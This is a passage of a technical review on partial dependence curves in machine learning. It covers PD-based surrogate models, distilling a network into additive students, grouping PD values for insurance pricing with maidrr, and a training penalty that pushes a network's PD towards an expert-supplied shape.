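Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the two smooth models predict values that are too high or too low away from the data, which distorts the height of their PD curves. Tree ensembles cannot predict beyond the values in their leaves, so their curves stay closer to the right scale. Selbæk and Hammer did not test this explanation.

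When the inputs were independent, refitting changed the explained share by less than half a percent for three of the models and made it slightly worse for the forest. Selbæk and Hammer therefore propose the gain from refitting as a warning sign of dependence between inputs that takes little computation. But the gain is hard to compare between models. On the same data with a correlation of 0.85, it averaged 4% for the forest and 59% for the network.

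A surrogate built from PD curves can reproduce the model well even when the curves don't describe the true function. The ridge model −0.14x₁ + 0.61x₂ is additive, so the sum of its PD curves matches it perfectly, but its slope for x₁ is −0.14 and the true slope is −0.5.

On 13 real datasets, the plain sum of PD curves explained 70% of the variance of the predictions on average, and 80% after refitting. ALE curves did about as well, with 71% and 81%. Selbæk and Hammer also built curves from Shapley values, averaging an input's Shapley values over cases with similar values of that input. These curves explained 80% without refitting and beat the PD curves on 12 of the 13 datasets. The Shapley curves were slightly worse than the PD curves when the inputs were independent.

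The x₁x₂ example shows how averaging over real cases can help reproduce predictions. At a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley-based curve for each input is 0.4(x² − 1), and the two curves together explain 92% of the variance because they include the part of the interaction that the correlation makes predictable from one input. As a result, they do not show the average effect of changing one input alone.

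The 70% for PD probably makes it look better than it is, because Selbæk and Hammer left out a dataset on which the PD surrogate for a support vector machine was so much worse than a constant that it dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure they warn about in their theory.

### Training an additive model on the predictions

Instead of adding up existing curves, an analyst can train an additive model directly on the fitted model's predictions. This is a form of distillation, in which a simple "student" model learns from the outputs of a complex "teacher". Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, chose the student's single-input curves hᵢ to minimise

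(1/n) Σ (f̂(x) − h₀ − h₁(x₁) − … − h_p(x_p))²,

summing over the n training rows. The student needs only the teacher's predictions for real cases, so the teacher never has to extrapolate to artificial combinations. Hooker and Mentch recommend distillation as one alternative to PD.

Tan and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 512 units as teachers. They built some students from splines and others from boosted trees, with similar results. The table compares the spline students with the sum of the teachers' PD curves. It shows each one's root mean squared difference from the teacher's output, on a different scale for each dataset.

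| Data | Spline student | Sum of PD curves |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Loan risk scores | 1.71 | 3.85 |
| Telescope signals | 1.75 | 3.17 |
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Credit risk | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The gaps on the loan and telescope data also appeared when Tan and colleagues compared the surrogates' predictions with the actual outcomes. On the loan data, the typical error was 2.34 for the student, 4.31 for the PD sum and 1.91 for the network. On the telescope data, where the task was to tell two kinds of signal apart, the student correctly ranked a random pair with one signal of each kind 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the PD sum and 94% for the network. On the other three datasets, the two surrogates were about equally accurate. Both did badly on bicycle rentals, with errors of about 1.0 compared with 0.38 for the network, presumably because rentals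 depend on interactions that no additive model can represent.

Tan and colleagues attribute PD's larger errors to its overly smooth curves and to PD not being designed to match the teacher's predictions. They did not vary the correlation between inputs, so their results do not show how much of the gap comes from extrapolation. With a much smaller network of eight hidden units, the loan errors were 2.82 for the student and 3.00 for the PD sum. These errors are consistent with large networks extrapolating more erratically, but the small network may also have learned weaker interactions.

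Tan and colleagues tested whether the student's curves reflect what the teacher has learned by adding 1 to the bicycle rental outcome wherever humidity was between 55 and 65 and retraining the teacher network. The new student's humidity curve rose by about 1 in that range. They also closely recovered the components of a known additive function from an accurate network, but the inputs in that test were independent, so PD would have had the same target.

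With correlated inputs, a flexible additive student approaches the fit that backfitting would give on the teacher's predictions. It therefore recovers the components of an additive teacher, but its curves depend on the correlation if the teacher contains interactions. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) note in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, a later version of the same work, that additive explanations differ in how they represent a model's non-additive parts. Distilled curves are therefore the better choice for approximating the teacher's predictions, but they do not estimate the PD when the teacher contains interactions.

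### Grouping values by their partial dependence

Insurers in many countries have to explain their prices to a regulator, which is easier with a table of risk factors than with thousands of trees. In *When stakes are high*, Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) present maidrr, a method that uses PD to turn a boosted model of insurance claims into such a table.

1. Fit a flexible model to the number of claims per policyholder.
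2. Compute the PD at every observed value of each input.
3. Group values with similar PDs. For ordered inputs such as age, only neighbouring values can share a group.
4. Select the strongest interactions between pairs of inputs and group their combinations in the same way, after subtracting the single-input PDs from the joint PD.
5. Fit a generalised linear model to the observed claims, using the groups as its inputs.

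The final model is a Poisson regression, in which belonging to a group multiplies the expected number of claims by a fixed factor. In a Norwegian portfolio, for example, a driver with an annual limit of 8,000 km is expected to make 47% as many claims as a similar driver without a limit, before a small correction for region.

To choose the number of groups k for an input, maidrr minimises

Σ w_q (z_q − z̃_q)² + λ log k.

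Here z_q is the PD at the qth value of the input, z̃_q is the average PD in its group, and w_q is the share of policyholders with that value. A larger λ gives fewer groups, and an input with only one group drops out of the model. Henckaerts and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation on the observed claims. In a Belgian portfolio, the method reduced 80 postal regions to 10 groups.

They tested maidrr on six motor insurance portfolios with between 67,856 and 677,925 policyholders. For comparison, they trained a linear model and a small decision tree on the boosted model's predictions. The table shows averages over the six portfolios. The middle column uses the Poisson deviance, a measure of prediction error for counts.

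| Surrogate | Increase in error over the boosted model | Share of the variance of its predictions explained |
|---|---|---|
| maidrr | 0.64% | 90% |
| Linear model | 4.79% | 75% |
| Decision tree | 1.97% | 78% |

The maidrr model had the smallest increase in error on all six portfolios, from 0.03% to 1.80%. On five of them, it also reproduced the boosted model's predictions better than the other surrogates, even though its final step used the claims rather than those predictions. However, the comparison does not isolate the value of grouping by PD, because the linear surrogate lacked interactions and the multiplicative form of a Poisson regression, and the tree was limited to four levels.

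Bias in the PDs matters less here than in a sum of curves, because maidrr uses the PDs only to group values. The regression then estimates each group's effect from the claims. If a PD has half the correct slope, the grouping may be too coarse, but the regression can still estimate the differences between groups correctly.

The method is more vulnerable when bias makes a PD flat. In the ridge example with a correlation of 0.9, the PD for x₁ becomes flat at a penalty of about 0.24. Grouping by PD would then merge all the values of x₁ and so drop x₁. A linear regression on x₂ alone would give x₂ a slope of 0.55 instead of 1, because the slope would also include part of the effect of x₁.

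Henckaerts and colleagues justify using PD by comparing it with ALE for five correlated vehicle characteristics, including weight, value and horsepower. The curves were very similar where there were many policyholders and differed mainly by vertical shifts elsewhere. This is good evidence that extrapolation had little effect on the grouping in that portfolio, but it cannot rule out regularisation bias, which affects both PD and ALE.

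### Penalising a network for the wrong partial dependence

Surrogates take the fitted model as given. In their 2026 work, Claes and colleagues use PD to change the model while it is being trained. An expert supplies the shape of the PD, such as a logarithm, and the network h minimises

(1 − λ) · (1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ · (1/m) Σ (PD_h(aⱼ) − s(aⱼ; φ))².

The first term is the prediction error on the n training cases. The second term is the squared distance between the network's PD and the shape s at m chosen values aⱼ of the selected inputs. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and φ contains the shape's parameters, including a multiplier and a constant.

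If the parameters φ are unknown, the procedure first fits the shape directly to the outcomes. It then alternates between training the network for 50 epochs and adjusting φ to bring the shape closer to the network's current PD. Predictions come from the network alone. Unlike a hybrid additive model, the method does not assume that the known effect is a separate term. The free multiplier and constant let the same formula cover sums and products, because the PD recovers a component's shape in both cases.

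The values aⱼ can be those in the training data or an even grid between chosen limits. With observed values, the penalty does not constrain the curve where the selected input has no data. An even grid also covers sparse regions and can extend beyond the training range if the expert trusts the shape there. In both cases, the remaining inputs come from the training data. The penalty slows training because it requires recomputing the PD as the network changes.

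#### Experiments

Claes and colleagues tested the penalty on two simulated problems and two real datasets. They tried both true and learned parameters on the simulated problems, but had to learn the parameters for the real data.

| Problem | Shape of the PD | Training cases | Extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test function, independent inputs | a · sin(b · x₀x₁) + c | 300, 150 or 50 | Train on x₀ up to 0.75, test above |
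| Product, inputs with correlation 0.5 | a · x₀³cos(b · x₀) + c | 300, 150 or 50 | Train on x₀ from −1.25 to 1.25, test outside |
| Concrete strength | a · ln(age) + c | 100, 50 or 25 | Train on ages up to 15 days, test on older samples |
| pH of inland waters | a · ln(alkalinity) + c | 100, 50 or 25 | Train on alkalinity below 250, test above |

When the training data covered the whole range, the penalty generally improved predictions, especially in small samples. On the product problem, networks with a penalty at observed values predicted about as well from 50 training cases as unpenalised networks did from 300, and networks with a grid penalty did much better still. On the concrete data, the benefit disappeared by 100 training cases.

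The benefit also depended on how hard the effect was to learn. In the standard test function, penalising the PD for the two linear terms changed almost nothing, because an ordinary network already learned them from 50 cases. The penalty helped with the squared term, which an ordinary network trained on 50 cases fitted as a straight line.

Where the penalty was applied mattered most in the extrapolation tests. On the product problem, penalising only observed values gave curves outside the training range that were close to those of an unpenalised network. On the water data, penalising only observed values gave the worst predictions of any method. The grid penalty did much better on both. Its errors on older concrete and more alkaline water were close to those of networks trained on the full range.

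But a grid cannot make up for badly estimated parameters. When Claes and colleagues removed cases with x₂ above 0.75 from the standard test function and trained on 50 cases, networks with learned parameters recovered the squared term poorly, wherever the penalty was placed.

The method also worked on a damped pendulum, where the known shape described the pull of gravity. Training on 25 trajectories with a grid penalty and the true parameters gave predictions about as accurate as training on 50 without a penalty.

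#### Wrong shapes and hybrid models

An expert's formula may be only roughly right. Claes and colleagues replaced the sine in the standard test function with a sum of sine and cosine waves that could approximate but not match it. This worked about as well as the correct formula with learned parameters, and better with 50 cases, probably because the approximation had no frequency to estimate.

When the penalty for concrete used a square root instead of a logarithm, networks trained on data covering all ages predicted no better than ordinary ones. In the extrapolation test, networks with the square-root penalty did almost as well as those with the logarithmic penalty. The good predictions for older concrete therefore do not confirm the logarithmic law. Much of the improvement seems to come from imposing a curve that keeps rising and gradually flattens.

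Hybrid additive models did best on the standard test function, which is a sum with independent inputs, as these models assume. The grid penalty was far more accurate on the product problem, where that assumption fails. The PD-based hybrid came close to the grid penalty in the extrapolation test on the concrete data, but the grid penalty was clearly better on the water data. The penalty is therefore a reasonable choice when an expert knows the shape of an average effect but doubts that the effect is additive.

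#### Whether correlation still matters

Claes and colleagues acknowledge that correlated inputs normally make PD curves less reliable, but say this does not affect their method because they impose the true algebraic form. They suggest that a grid penalty may even make PD more faithful by forcing the network to use the selected inputs instead of correlated ones.

This argument is strongest when the parameters are known, because the penalty then gives the network information that the data lack. A network that satisfies the penalty then has the right partial dependence, however correlated the inputs are. When the parameters are learned, the shape may fit a wrong curve just as well as the right one.

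A linear calculation, which is not a published result, illustrates the difficulty. The true function is −0.5x₁ + x₂, the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the known shape is a straight line in x₁ with unknown slope b. A linear model replaces the network, λ is 0.5 and the data are unlimited. The initial fit to the outcomes gives b = 0.4, the slope of the conditional average. Each round then fits the model by minimising the loss and sets b to the model's PD slope. The estimate of b is 0.26 after one round, −0.12 after five and −0.47 after twenty.

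The estimates approach −0.5, but the model would have reached that value immediately without the penalty. The penalty pulls the model towards the wrong initial slope and has no effect once b matches the PD's slope. If the model also had the ridge penalty from the earlier example, at the same strength relative to the prediction error, the slope would settle at −0.14, as it does without the PD penalty. Knowing that an effect is linear does not help determine its slope when the model's PD is already a straight line.

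A more distinctive shape does provide information. Few curves resemble x₀³cos(πx₀), so imposing that form rules out most of the errors a network could make. This may explain the good results on the product problem, the only simulated test with correlated inputs. The correlation between those inputs was only 0.5, so the argument remains untested under strong correlation.

#### What a correct average guarantees

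Even a perfect PD gives little information about individual predictions, because many functions have the same PD. A function's PD stays the same when we add any term that averages zero over the remaining inputs at every value of x_S.

To see how much the penalty can control, draw x_S and x_C independently from their marginal distributions. The mean squared difference between the network and the true function then splits into two parts:

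E[(h − f)²] = E[(PD_h − PD_f)²] + E[Var(h − f | x_S)].

The variance is taken over x_C at a fixed x_S. When the PD is correct, the PD difference is zero, but the variance can still be arbitrarily large. For example, if the inputs are independent standard normals, the true function is x₁, and the network has learned x₁ + 5x₁x₂, then the network's PD is correct but its root-mean-square error is 5.

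The prediction error in the loss has to rule out such functions. It can do this when the inputs are independent and there are enough data, because the cases then cover all combinations of inputs. When the inputs are strongly correlated, the network can also satisfy the penalty by changing its predictions only where there are no data, which would correct its PD without improving its accuracy on real cases. Networks usually learn smoother functions, and in the experiments better PDs often came with better predictions, but the penalty itself does not ensure this.

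In the product problem, averaging over x₁ hides how much the effect of x₀ depends on it. The true function is 15x₀³cos(πx₀) · (x₁ − 1)²/2. When x₁ = 1, x₀ has no effect on the outcome, and when x₁ = −1, its effect is about 2.7 times as large as in the PD. A network that ignored x₁ and predicted the PD for every input would incur no penalty.

Claes and colleagues propose that future work penalise ICE curves, to handle effects that cancel out when averaged. This would constrain individual predictions directly, but an expert would need to know how the effect varies from case to case as well as its average shape.
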